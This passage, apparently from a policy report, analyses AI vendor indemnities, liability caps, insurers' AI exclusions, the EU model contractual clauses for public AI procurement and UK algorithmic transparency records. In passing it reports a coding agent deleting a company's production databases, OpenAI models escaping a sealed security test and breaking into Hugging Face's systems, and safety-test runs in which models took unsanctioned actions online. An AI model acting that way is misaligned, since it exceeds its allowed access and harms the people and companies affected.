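No customer appears to have publicly invoked one of these indemnities. Rights holders have good reasons to sue developers rather than customers, since developers have more money and one lawsuit can cover millions of outputs. In June 2025, for example, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, not its users, over pictures of the studios' characters.

Vendors may have paid or refused indemnity claims despite the lack of public cases. A vendor that settles a claim early has good reason to keep the terms private. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, a customer that thinks the vendor has wrongly refused to pay must usually go to arbitration, and arbitrators don't normally publish their decisions.

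Indemnifying customers may cost a vendor little. As a hypothetical example, suppose a vendor has a million business customers, one in 100,000 gets sued each year, and each case costs $500,000 in legal fees and damages. The vendor would pay $5 million a year for ten cases, or $5 per customer. If lawsuits were ten times as common, it would pay $50 per customer, which it could probably still absorb. The exclusions would reduce both figures.

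The average cost of claims worries a vendor less than the chance that many arrive together. Unlike car crashes, which are mostly independent of one another, copyright claims can be linked because all of a vendor's customers use the same few models. If a court ruled that a popular coding model routinely copied protected software, thousands of customers could face claims in the same year, which would make an uncapped indemnity very expensive.

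Vendors can limit this risk by narrowing their indemnities. In February 2026 AWS stopped indemnifying customers of six media services against patent claims over codecs, the methods for compressing audio and video. The change followed failed negotiations with patent holders whose fees AWS called unreasonable, according to The Biggish's *AWS drops patent indemnification for media codecs, pushes liability to customers*. If claims over AI outputs became common, vendors could drop those indemnities too, and customers would lose the protection as they began to need it.

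Some contracts limit a vendor's ability to weaken its indemnity. OpenAI can't materially reduce its indemnity for outputs without the customer's written agreement, and Microsoft's terms generally stay fixed until a subscription is renewed. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively. A buyer that wants lasting protection should therefore check the length of the contract as well as the wording of the indemnity.

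So far, vendors have mostly been adding products to their indemnities. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS extended its cover to three more services in August 2026. But OpenAI gives no indemnity for Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions and could easily produce one that sounds like a famous actor. Buyers can treat such gaps as a possible sign of legal risk, because a vendor has an obvious reason to withhold indemnity where it expects claims.

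Buyers can learn less from whether a vendor offers an indemnity, because nearly every large vendor has offered one since early 2024. These vendors may all be careful, but more likely the promise costs so little that careless vendors can make it too. An indemnity can still be valuable to the customer, just as fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner who learns nothing from the policy about whether the house will burn down.

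### Whether it changes the products

An indemnity gives the vendor a reason to prevent claims that it would otherwise leave to its customers. Suppose a filter costs the vendor in the example $1 million a year and would prevent four of the ten lawsuits. A vendor that has to pay for all ten saves $2 million, so it should install the filter. If its customers bear the cost instead, it saves nothing directly, although it might still install the filter to attract customers or protect itself.

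Exclusions weaken this incentive. If the vendor could refuse to pay in eight of the ten cases, it would pay for only two, at a total of $1 million. A filter that prevented four in ten of those would save it $400,000, which is less than the filter costs. The weak cover for famous characters therefore also gives vendors less reason to stop their models from drawing those characters.

Vendors can also choose the cheapest way to reduce claims. Developers can make models memorise less, for instance by removing duplicates from the training data, but they have to do this before or during training. They can add a filter at any time to compare finished text with a list of protected works, but it misses looser resemblances, such as a fox with the same face and scarf in a new pose.

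Licensing training data is the most expensive option, and it is hard to credit indemnities for developers choosing it. Adobe had trained Firefly mainly on licensed stock pictures and out-of-copyright works before it promised to indemnify customers, so the indemnity probably wasn't why Adobe bought the licences. More likely, the licences made the indemnity cheap to offer. The same promise would have cost more for a developer that had copied pictures from all over the internet. But the promise stopped setting Adobe apart once companies with less careful training data offered it too.

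Lawsuits against developers are a much stronger incentive than indemnities. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement would pay for 3,000 customer cases at $500,000 each. A developer facing claims of that size has reason to filter outputs and buy data lawfully even if it offers no indemnity, so indemnities can explain only part of why developers do either.

The conditions have a clearer effect on customers. A company that builds a writing or coding tool on OpenAI's models through Azure loses Microsoft's indemnity unless it turns on a filter against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Microsoft requires the filter because jailbreaks can extract copyrighted text, but people also use them to get help with weapons. Some companies that turn on the filter to stay covered for copyright claims may therefore also block a few dangerous requests. The safety benefit is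 probably small, since anyone whose request fails can try a service without the filter.

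## Liability caps, warranties and insurance for other harms

Under AI contracts, the customer usually bears most of the loss if a product gives a wrong answer, leaks data or deletes the wrong files, but copyright is an exception.

### What the standard terms promise

A warranty is a contractual promise about what a product is or does. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of their output and makes customers solely responsible for checking it. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and requires customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. If the hospital's note-taking assistant records the wrong dose, the developer of the underlying model probably hasn't breached a warranty.

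OpenAI's warranty is narrow, but many vendors don't offer even that. The contract-analysis firm TermScout found that 17% of AI vendors warranted that their products would match the documentation, compared with 42% of software vendors in general, according to the consultant Brandon Sneider's site State of AI.

Developers promise more about data. OpenAI commits to specified security measures, and both it and Anthropic agree not to train on business customers' data, though OpenAI may if the customer consents. A leak may therefore be a breach of contract, but the usual cap of 12 months' fees limits what the customer can recover. Both companies also normally exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts that exclusion if OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties, but the cap still applies. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to contracts, found the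 same 12-month cap in OpenAI's January 2026 terms. Anthropic makes no exception for data breaches.

Negotiated software contracts often set a higher cap for data breaches, typically two or three times the annual fees, according to State of AI. A hospital that paid $60,000 a year could recover up to $180,000, less than a tenth of the cost of a $2 million leak.

Vendors' liability terms make no special provision for harmful actions by AI systems. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS, a software company, as Salangsang (2026) recounts in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* Anthropic's terms exclude damages for lost data and lost profits, so a customer with that kind of loss might not recover even its fees. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. Its liability caps do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while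 Anthropic's terms make an exception only for indemnities.

These caps have changed little. When the contract-software company Zuva compared AI vendors' terms in spring 2023, OpenAI's cap was 12 months' fees or $100, whichever was greater, and Anthropic's was six months' fees or $100. Both companies have since given customers more protection only against copyright claims, probably because such claims are rare, whereas models make mistakes every day.

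There is also a reasonable argument for leaving customers with the cost of mistakes, because they know better than the developer how an answer will be used. A hospital knows when an answer will go on a drug chart, and it can have a doctor check the chart. But the hospital can't retrain the model, and a developer that pays almost nothing for errors has less reason to do so.

### What a cap does to incentives

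If a failure has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, a vendor whose liability is capped at *C* expects to pay its customer *p* × min(*L*, *C*). With a $1 million cap, a 5% chance of an $800,000 loss to the buyer costs the vendor $40,000 in expectation, the same as it would without a cap. A 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss costs society $1 million in expectation but costs the vendor only $1,000 under the contract.

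Suppose the vendor could halve the probability of either loss. This would reduce its expected payments by $20,000 for the smaller loss and $500 for the larger one. A vendor that considered only these payments would spend up to 40 times as much on halving the smaller loss's probability, even though the risk of the larger loss is 25 times as costly to society.

A cap based on fees can also weaken the incentive to prevent ordinary failures. If liability is capped at one year's fees of $12,000, a 5% chance of an $800,000 loss costs the vendor an expected $600. The vendor may still fix the fault to keep the customer, but only if the customer is likely to notice it.

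However, a cap binds only the parties to the contract. An injured patient never agreed to it and can sue the developer for the full loss. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, as Allen (2026) notes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS. Allen also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a sealed cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, so no cap limited what it could claim, but it also had no contractual right to compensation. It asked for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences. By September, OpenAI had not agreed to provide it.

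If the $1 billion loss in the example fell on outsiders who could prove the vendor was at fault, a vendor with enough money to pay would face the full $1 million expected cost. But some of that cost may pass back to the customer, because OpenAI's customers owe it an uncapped indemnity that also covers applications they build on its models. If a patient sued OpenAI over the hospital's assistant, OpenAI could make the small vendor that built it cover the cost.

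For the largest harms, a company's wealth limits what it pays, as the cap does in the formula. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay what a court orders. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected cost is $100,000, or 1% of the expected harm.

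This argument covers only financial incentives, and developers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, including the harm to their own staff. It also doesn't apply to harms a developer can afford to pay for. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement shows that courts can make a large developer pay a large sum. But the threat of lawsuits gives a developer no additional reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster from becoming a $1 trillion one.

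### General insurers retreat

Companies usually insure themselves against losses they can't recover from a vendor. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office to exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses that injure people, damage property or defame someone. The broadest clause removes all three kinds of cover where the harm arises from generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). A shop with this clause in its policy might have to pay an injured customer's claim itself if its chatbot had told the customer to mix two cleaning products that are dangerous together.

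Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

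It is less clear how many businesses have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force by mid-2026. But one filing may apply to many policies or to none. AIG, for example, got permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. A business with such a policy may not find out whether it has cover until it makes a claim.

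Insurers may exclude AI agents next. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for them. Hill and Pocock, of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, point out that vendors' caps and narrow indemnities already leave companies that deploy AI exposed. An exclusion also removes insurance, the other obvious source of payment.

### Specialist policies and their tests

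The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI insurance, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Demand was stronger among companies with greater exposure and worse past failures. This worries insurers because a price based on the average company will attract the riskiest ones.

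Specialist insurers try to solve this by examining the product or its owner first. Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, sold since 2018, the insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an error rate for a particular use of AI, and the insurer pays if the system does worse. Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it. Such an evaluation is much better evidence of accuracy than the unexplained percentages vendors put on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, because Munich Re loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

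Armilla, which sells policies backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover for underperformance, hallucinations and regulatory violations. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its insurance to the AIUC-1 tests. Beazley, a more general insurer, asks customers about their AI governance as a condition of cover, a requirement closer to a questionnaire than a test.

Some of the newest insurance products cover AI agents. Cowbell launched a policy for small firms in November 2026, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026). If that works, Harbor would know far more about its customers' behaviour than an insurer that sends a form once a year.

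Developers themselves can't buy nearly enough insurance to cover the claims they face. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

### Could insurers regulate AI?

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, require them to adopt safeguards, or refuse to insure them. US car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, argues that AI insurers would have similar reasons to seek out well-run clients, and notes that cyber insurers assess a company's security before insuring it.

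Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else will pay for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when the benefits outweigh this "moral hazard". Trout says the answer depends partly on distortions such as judgment-proofness, which is when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes. To improve safety much, insurers need to be able to price losses, see enough repeated events to learn from, and sell policies with limits near the size of the harm.

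| Harm | Can insurers price it? | Does it recur? | Are limits near the size of the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | For narrow, measurable tasks | Yes | Usually |
| Data breaches | Yes, though less reliably as AI changes attacks | Yes | Probably for most breaches |
| Catastrophes | No | No | No |

Hallucinations are a promising case for insurance. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin's database had 1,314 court cases involving them, mostly about lawyers citing decisions that don't exist, according to State of AI. Allen argues that insurers can't estimate an average AI loss because losses from false content range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over its chatbot's mistake to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But that range includes piracy claims and a deepfake fraud, which have little to do with chatbots giving wrong answers. An insurer covering one kind of product could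 expect a much narrower range of losses.

As with copyright claims, though, many losses could occur at once. If an update to a popular model caused $100,000 of losses at each of 10,000 companies, insurers would owe $1 billion, even though each claim was well within its policy's limit. An insurer could reduce this risk by limiting how many customers it covers on the same model, but only if it knows which models they use.

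Data breaches meet the conditions best. Insurers have sold cyber policies since the late 1990s, and a series of large breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them claims to learn from. Yet in a 2025 study that Allen discusses, the cyber insurance scholars Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked customers shallow questions and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. The three conditions are therefore not enough, because insurers must also be able to check what customers do and be willing to lose business by insisting on those checks.

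Allen replies that cyber insurers lacked good standards, a shared pool of incident data and ways to inspect their customers, and that governments could help provide all three for AI. That seems plausible for ordinary failures. Pooled reports would also help insurers price the risk of harmful actions by AI agents. Such actions are becoming less rare. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

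Catastrophes fail all three conditions, and better data would only partly help. Nobody can learn the frequency of AI-assisted epidemics from claims. A policy limit also affects an insurer the way a liability cap affects a vendor. With a $50 million limit, a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss costs the insurer an expected $50,000. The insurer could afford to cut the premium by at most that amount for a customer that eliminated the risk, although society would gain an expected $1 million.

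Governments could require more insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes mandatory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, so that victims of those harms need not prove fault. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear power. The US government has backed nuclear operators' insurance since 1957 because private insurers would not cover the whole risk at a price the operators could afford. Allen objects that reactors are few, easy to find and under one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses may use the same AI model.

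That objection is stronger for faults spread across many customers than for a developer's decision to release a dangerous model, because insurers could inspect each of the few leading developers. If developers had to carry $10 billion of cover, their insurers would have a strong reason to inspect them. But if the government paid for everything above $10 billion, those insurers would have no more reason to prevent a $1 trillion loss than a $10 billion one.

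## The European Union's model clauses for public buyers

A public body that finds a vendor's standard terms too weak can propose its own. Amsterdam wrote such terms in 2018 for the algorithms it bought. The city wanted to be open with residents about these systems, so it first needed suppliers to be open with it, as Prinsen and Naves explain in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (2023). After the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, Naves, a lawyer at the Dutch firm Pels Rijcken, adapted Amsterdam's clauses for the rest of the EU and added duties from the draft law. *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (Naves, 2023) argues that this would let buyers start reducing risks before the law took effect.

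A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the EU's model contractual clauses for AI (MCC-AI) in September 2023 and updated them on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. Using them is voluntary. The Public Buyers Community's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* has a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary on how to use both.

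Under the AI Act, AI is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of a regulated product or if its use is on a list of those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The list includes sorting job applications and deciding who gets certain public services.

Neither version is a complete contract, so the Public Buyers Community's *EU model contractual AI clauses to pilot in procurements of AI* tells buyers to attach the clauses to an agreement that already covers payment, acceptance and liability. The light version has no clauses on the supplier's quality management system, its compliance check before delivery, the public register or the buyer's right to an audit, according to Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

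### What the high-risk version requires

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) have 21 articles and eight annexes. The table covers the main duties.

| Articles | What the supplier must do | What the buyer must add or decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Risk management | Identify, reduce and document risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system before delivery | The system's purpose (Annex A) |
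| 3. Data governance | Use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible | A list of the data sets (Annex B) |
| 4. Documentation | Hand over technical documents and instructions | Whether they must be in English |
| 5. Logs | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls until the contract ends | Whether to require real-time access |
| 6. Transparency | Make the output clear enough for staff to interpret | The measures required (Annex E, blank) |
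| 7. Human oversight | Let staff monitor, override and stop the system | Any specific measures (Annex F, blank) |
| 8. Accuracy and security | Reach an "appropriate level" of both | Accuracy levels (Annex G, blank) and security measures (Annex H, nearly blank) |
| 10–11. Quality and conformity | Set up a quality management system and check its own compliance | Nothing |
| 12 and 14. Rights and explanation | Help assess the effects on fundamental rights and explain individual decisions | Whether to include these optional duties |
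| 15–18. Data rights | Use the buyer's data only for the contract, delete it on request, and cover claims over intellectual property and data protection | Exceptions for particular data sets (Annex B) |
| 19–20. Register and audit | Supply information for a public register and cooperate with audits | Whether to include the register |

The supplier must keep meeting the requirements in Articles 2 to 8 until the contract ends, and normally can't charge extra for the work.

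Some of these duties are weaker than they look. Under Article 2, the supplier judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable, much as a company certified under ISO 42001 sets its own criteria. The "conformity assessment" in Article 11 is the supplier's check of its own paperwork, so it amounts to self-disclosure.

The audit right is much stronger than a questionnaire. Once a year, or after a substantial change to the system, the buyer can send in an auditor, who can interview the supplier's staff and visit its offices. Because the buyer chooses and pays the auditor, the supplier can't pick a lenient one. The buyer must also pay the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit finds a breach. A small town is unlikely to spend €40,000 auditing a supplier it pays €60,000 a year. But a buyer may publish the audit's conclusions, so a single audit could warn every other town considering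 the same product.

### A city buys a benefits system

Suppose a city wants software that reads applications for housing benefit and shows caseworkers which applicants seem to qualify. This use is high-risk, so the city chooses the full version of the model clauses. The city receives 20,000 applications a year, 12,000 of them from people who qualify.

Under the risk management clause, the vendor must deliver a record of the risks it found, what it did about them and how it tested the system. One risk is that the software rejects people who qualify and busy caseworkers accept the rejections. The city must describe the software's purpose carefully in Annex A, because the vendor has to consider only risks from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The vendor must test against thresholds set in advance, but the clause doesn't specify who sets them, so the city should insist that both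 sides agree on them. The city can easily prove a breach if the vendor delivers no record, but a thin record is harder to challenge because the vendor decides which risks are acceptable.

The accuracy clause requires the vendor to deliver an appropriately accurate system, and the city must specify the required accuracy in Annex G. It might write "95%", which allows 1,000 errors a year. If all of them were wrongful rejections, the software would reject more than 8% of the people who qualify. A better requirement would cap wrongful rejections at 1% of the people who qualify, or 120 a year. The city could test this on 300 old applications that caseworkers had rightly approved. If the software rejected none of them, the city could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. To be equally confident about applicants who write in a second language, the city would need another 300 such applications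 from that group.

If the software turns out to reject 4% of qualifying applicants, the vendor has clearly broken the 1% limit. If the city had left Annex G blank, it would have to argue that 4% isn't "appropriate", and the vendor could reply that caseworkers make mistakes too.

The optional explanation clause requires the vendor to supply the information needed to explain a particular result to the person affected. If the city includes the clause, it should also specify what counts as an explanation, such as the rule the applicant failed and the passage in the application that showed it. The clause is hard to meet for a vendor whose product runs on a language model, because the model can write a plausible reason for a rejection that may not be what caused it. If the vendor can't explain a decision, it has broken the clause, and the city may have to decide the case again by hand.

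In all three cases, once the vendor has reason to think the system breaks the clauses, it must correct the fault immediately and tell the city. The city can also order an audit and set a deadline for repairs, and a vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. However, the sentence that creates this procedure refers to breaches of "this article", which is the article on audits. A vendor could argue that the procedure covers only a failure to cooperate with the auditor, so the city should change "article" to "Agreement" before signing.

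The main contract and national law determine how much a vendor owes if it defaults. Suppose the software rejected 4,240 applications in six months, and the city must recheck them all at a cost of €50 each, or €212,000 in total. If the main contract caps liability at one year's fees of €100,000, the vendor will pay less than half of that. The indemnity in Article 18 wouldn't cover most lawsuits over wrongful rejections either, because it is limited to infringements of intellectual property, data protection and equivalent rights.

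### The model underneath

The city's vendor probably builds on a model from another company, which isn't a party to the city's contract. The clauses don't mention general-purpose models or require the vendor to pass its obligations on to the model's developer.

The clauses require the vendor to describe in its technical documentation any pre-trained systems it got from others, how it used or changed them, and the licences involved. This is more than the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet requires, but it doesn't include the developer's test results.

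The data clause fits these products badly. The vendor promises that "all data sets used in the development" of the system are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it has never seen the developer's training data. Leaving that data out of Annex B wouldn't obviously help, because the definition covers every data set, whether or not the annex lists it. According to a drafting note, the article presupposes that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. An honest vendor would ask to rewrite the clause, but a careless one might sign it unread and make the city a promise that nobody could keep.

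Updates are another problem. The vendor must repeat its conformity assessment when it substantially modifies the system. If only the developer makes changes, the vendor can argue that this duty doesn't apply, although its product must still meet the accuracy level in Annex G. A small vendor that promises the city 1% without a matching promise from the developer must bear the difference or decide not to bid. Living-in.EU's *Procurement Clauses of AI* reports that participants in a 2023 workshop on the clauses were already worried about small suppliers' access to public contracts.

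*Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) criticises the 2023 version for not distinguishing between the duties of the many companies that may contribute to one product. The Act itself goes further, requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a contract with the suppliers of its components, and developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them, as *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes. The EU's AI Office is supposed to draft voluntary model terms for these supplier contracts, but it had not published any by November 2026, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). That paper argues that developers should tell vendors whether their models are suitable for high-risk uses and on what conditions. The model terms would give the city's vendor a text to show a developer that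 otherwise offers only its standard contract.

### Empty shell or starting point

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar and the clauses' most persistent critic, called them a "conveyor belt" in 2023 because they would carry the AI Act's shortcomings into public contracts. The self-assessment in Article 11 is an example, because the Act also lets most vendors of listed high-risk systems assess themselves. He also warned that if vendors could decide whether a use was high-risk, buyers might choose the light version to avoid work.

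The more damaging criticism is that the clauses are "primarily an empty regulatory shell". They require appropriate accuracy, transparency and oversight but leave buyers to define these in the annexes. Buyers without technical staff will copy a standard or accept whatever the vendor proposes. The few that could fill in the annexes well would probably have written similar clauses anyway. The clauses might even do harm if officials assume that attaching them to a contract has solved the problem. Sanchez-Graells would rather have an independent authority approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards they rely on.

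The 2025 update did little to answer this. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* (Sanchez-Graells) criticizes the new text for mostly tidying up references to the Act, leaving Annex G blank and adding a commentary with little practical guidance. The new text also has a cross-reference error, as the definition of "Intended Purpose" refers readers to Annex B but the space for it is in Annex A.

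Defenders of the clauses concede much of this. O'Connell, in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, calls them "building blocks" that remind procurement officers of things they might miss, and accepts that officers still have to turn them into measurable requirements. Wall says buyers can choose the clauses that suit them, and thinks even the light version is often more than they need. Wall also suggests that vendors could meet the quality management clause by maintaining an ISO 9001 certificate. ISO 9001 is a general quality standard open to companies in any industry, so on that reading buyers would learn very little about the AI from the clause.

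A central drafter could not sensibly set one number in Annex G for every purchase, because an error rate that is tolerable for finding potholes would be far too high for deciding housing benefit claims. But the Commission could publish sample annexes for common purchases, which is close to what Sanchez-Graells asks for. Italy's digital agency, AgID, has started on something similar. Its *Bozza degli strumenti a supporto dell’applicazione delle linee guida per l’IA*, a draft specification for AI tenders, refers to forthcoming worked examples for particular uses.

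The clauses also make a vendor's accuracy claims enforceable, an advantage that neither side stresses. A vendor that writes "99% accurate" in Annex G has breached its contract if the system reaches only 90%, whereas it would risk little by making the same claim on a FactSheet. A city can enforce the number even if the vendor proposed it, as long as the city also settles how to measure accuracy. This would probably help unskilled buyers more than the long articles on risk and quality management, but only if they fill in the annex, and they may well not. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) complains that when tenders mention how staff will interact with an AI system at all, they leave decisions about its behaviour to suppliers.

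### Who uses the clauses

There is very little public evidence on how the clauses work in practice. The network behind them asked public bodies to try them and report back, and in November 2023 the Commission's research centre was planning a tool for collecting feedback. By March 2025, public bodies had reported more than 900 uses of AI to the Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch, but that is a count of AI projects, not of contracts with these clauses. The resources listed alongside the Public Buyers Community's *Public Sector Tech Watch* include an interview about Amsterdam's experience with its own clauses and a protocol that Barcelona wrote for itself, but no account of a purchase made with the European clauses.

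The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* calls the model clauses "battle-tested" and says private companies are increasingly adopting them, but it names no company or contract. Public bodies may be using the clauses without reporting it, since reporting is voluntary and brings them no benefit.

EU public bodies must publish tender documents for larger purchases. Researchers could search these for the clauses' distinctive phrases, then count how many buyers had put a figure in Annex G. If most had left it blank, Sanchez-Graells would be right about how the clauses work in practice.

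### A longer wait for the law

The commentary describes the clauses as a stopgap "until the AI Act is fully applicable". The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as deciding on benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028.

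The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Buyers therefore still can't fill in Annex G by citing a European standard on accuracy. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment only gave the EU more time.

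The delay makes the clauses more useful. If the city signs its contract in January 2027, for at least eleven months the contract will be its main way to make the vendor test for wrongful rejections or keep logs. A city that waits for the Act to impose these duties could run the software on 18,000 applications in the meantime.

### Whether buyers ask about catastrophic risk

The risk management clause covers risks from the city's own software to people's health, safety or rights. The vendor wouldn't have to consider whether someone elsewhere could use the same underlying model to help make a biological weapon, because that would be neither the software's purpose nor a foreseeable misuse of it.

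EU law deals with that danger separately, through duties on the developers of the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model, and is relevant only to a small number of companies, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. According to the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers that follow this chapter must, for example, set out in a safety framework who oversees these risks, who is responsible for managing them and who checks the work, and must give those people enough staff, money and computing power.

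The model clauses don't cover any of this. The Code was still a draft in March 2025, so they could hardly have cited it, but they could have included a request for the developer's safety framework. It is unknown whether individual public bodies have added one. The defence of the FactSheet's similar omission applies here too. In addition, the AI Office can inspect developers, whose duties are the same whether or not the city asks about them.

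Still, the city could easily add a line to Annex C requiring the vendor to name the model, say whether its developer follows the safety chapter, and link to the framework. The answer would be modest evidence at best, because following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act, and a city official is unlikely to know whether a framework is any good.

Buyers would put more pressure on developers that don't follow the chapter if they refused to buy products built on those developers' models. Many vendors can switch models with a few weeks' work, so they might switch to keep a city as a customer. Losing one city's housing software would be trivial to a developer, but if national governments and large agencies set the same condition, the developer could lose enough business to reconsider.

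## British transparency records and procurement notices

The European clauses try to control AI vendors through contracts, while the British government has relied more on public disclosure. Since February 2024, it has required departments to publish a record of each AI tool that affects the public, using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Anyone can read the records on GOV.UK.

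### Who must publish, and what

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers departments, as well as arm's-length bodies that deal with the public, such as HM Land Registry. They must publish a record once they pilot a tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about particular people or organisations.

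Whether software needs a transparency record can depend on how it is used. An archive that uses AI to turn old handwriting into text needn't publish one, but a department that uses the same software to read application forms must, because it might misread some applicants' writing. A civil servant who asks Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting is also exempt.

Councils and police forces may publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) but don't have to. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted two from the police in its *Response* to a freedom of information request. Government departments are required to publish records by policy, not by law. In its *ATRS joint letter* (2024), Public Law Project blamed the lack of a legal duty for the standard's failure to achieve its aims.

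Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2 is for journalists, campaigners and other public bodies, and covers the supplier, the official responsible, how staff use the output, how people can appeal, the model, its performance, the data and the risks.

The buyer's own staff write the record, whereas vendors fill in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet. Most teams need three to five hours to write it once they have the information, according to the UK government's guidance for officials, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). A central team then checks that the record is complete and readable, but the guidance stresses that this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself".

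Officials decide what to withhold by imagining that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. They can leave out whatever they could refuse to release, such as details that would help fraudsters evade a check, but they should use the exemption for commercial secrets sparingly. According to the policy, vendors who sell tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and buyers should make this clear in the invitation to tender.

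The standard affects vendors only through their customers. A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that suppliers must provide enough information for the records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). But under the guidance, officials who lack information should ask their contact at the supplier and explain why transparency matters. If the supplier worries about its intellectual property, officials can go through the questions with it. This amounts to asking for a favour, and an official whose contract doesn't require the information may have no better option.

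Departments seeking approval for high-risk digital spending must also explain how they will publish records for any tools in scope. Answering "no" doesn't lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

### One council's rent software

In January 2025, Camden Council in London published a record for RentSense, a product from the software company Mobysoft. RentSense analyses tenants' rent payments and gives housing officers a weekly list of people to contact about arrears. Camden's rent arrears were nearly £18 million in December 2023. The council published the record voluntarily, since councils are not required to do so.

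| Subject | What the record contains | Who supplied it | What a reader could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Mobysoft Limited and its company number | Camden | That the company exists |
| Data | Rent transactions, with under-18s excluded | Camden, which validates the data feed | Little without seeing the feed |
| Model version | "Unknown (supplier did not share)" | Nobody | Nothing |
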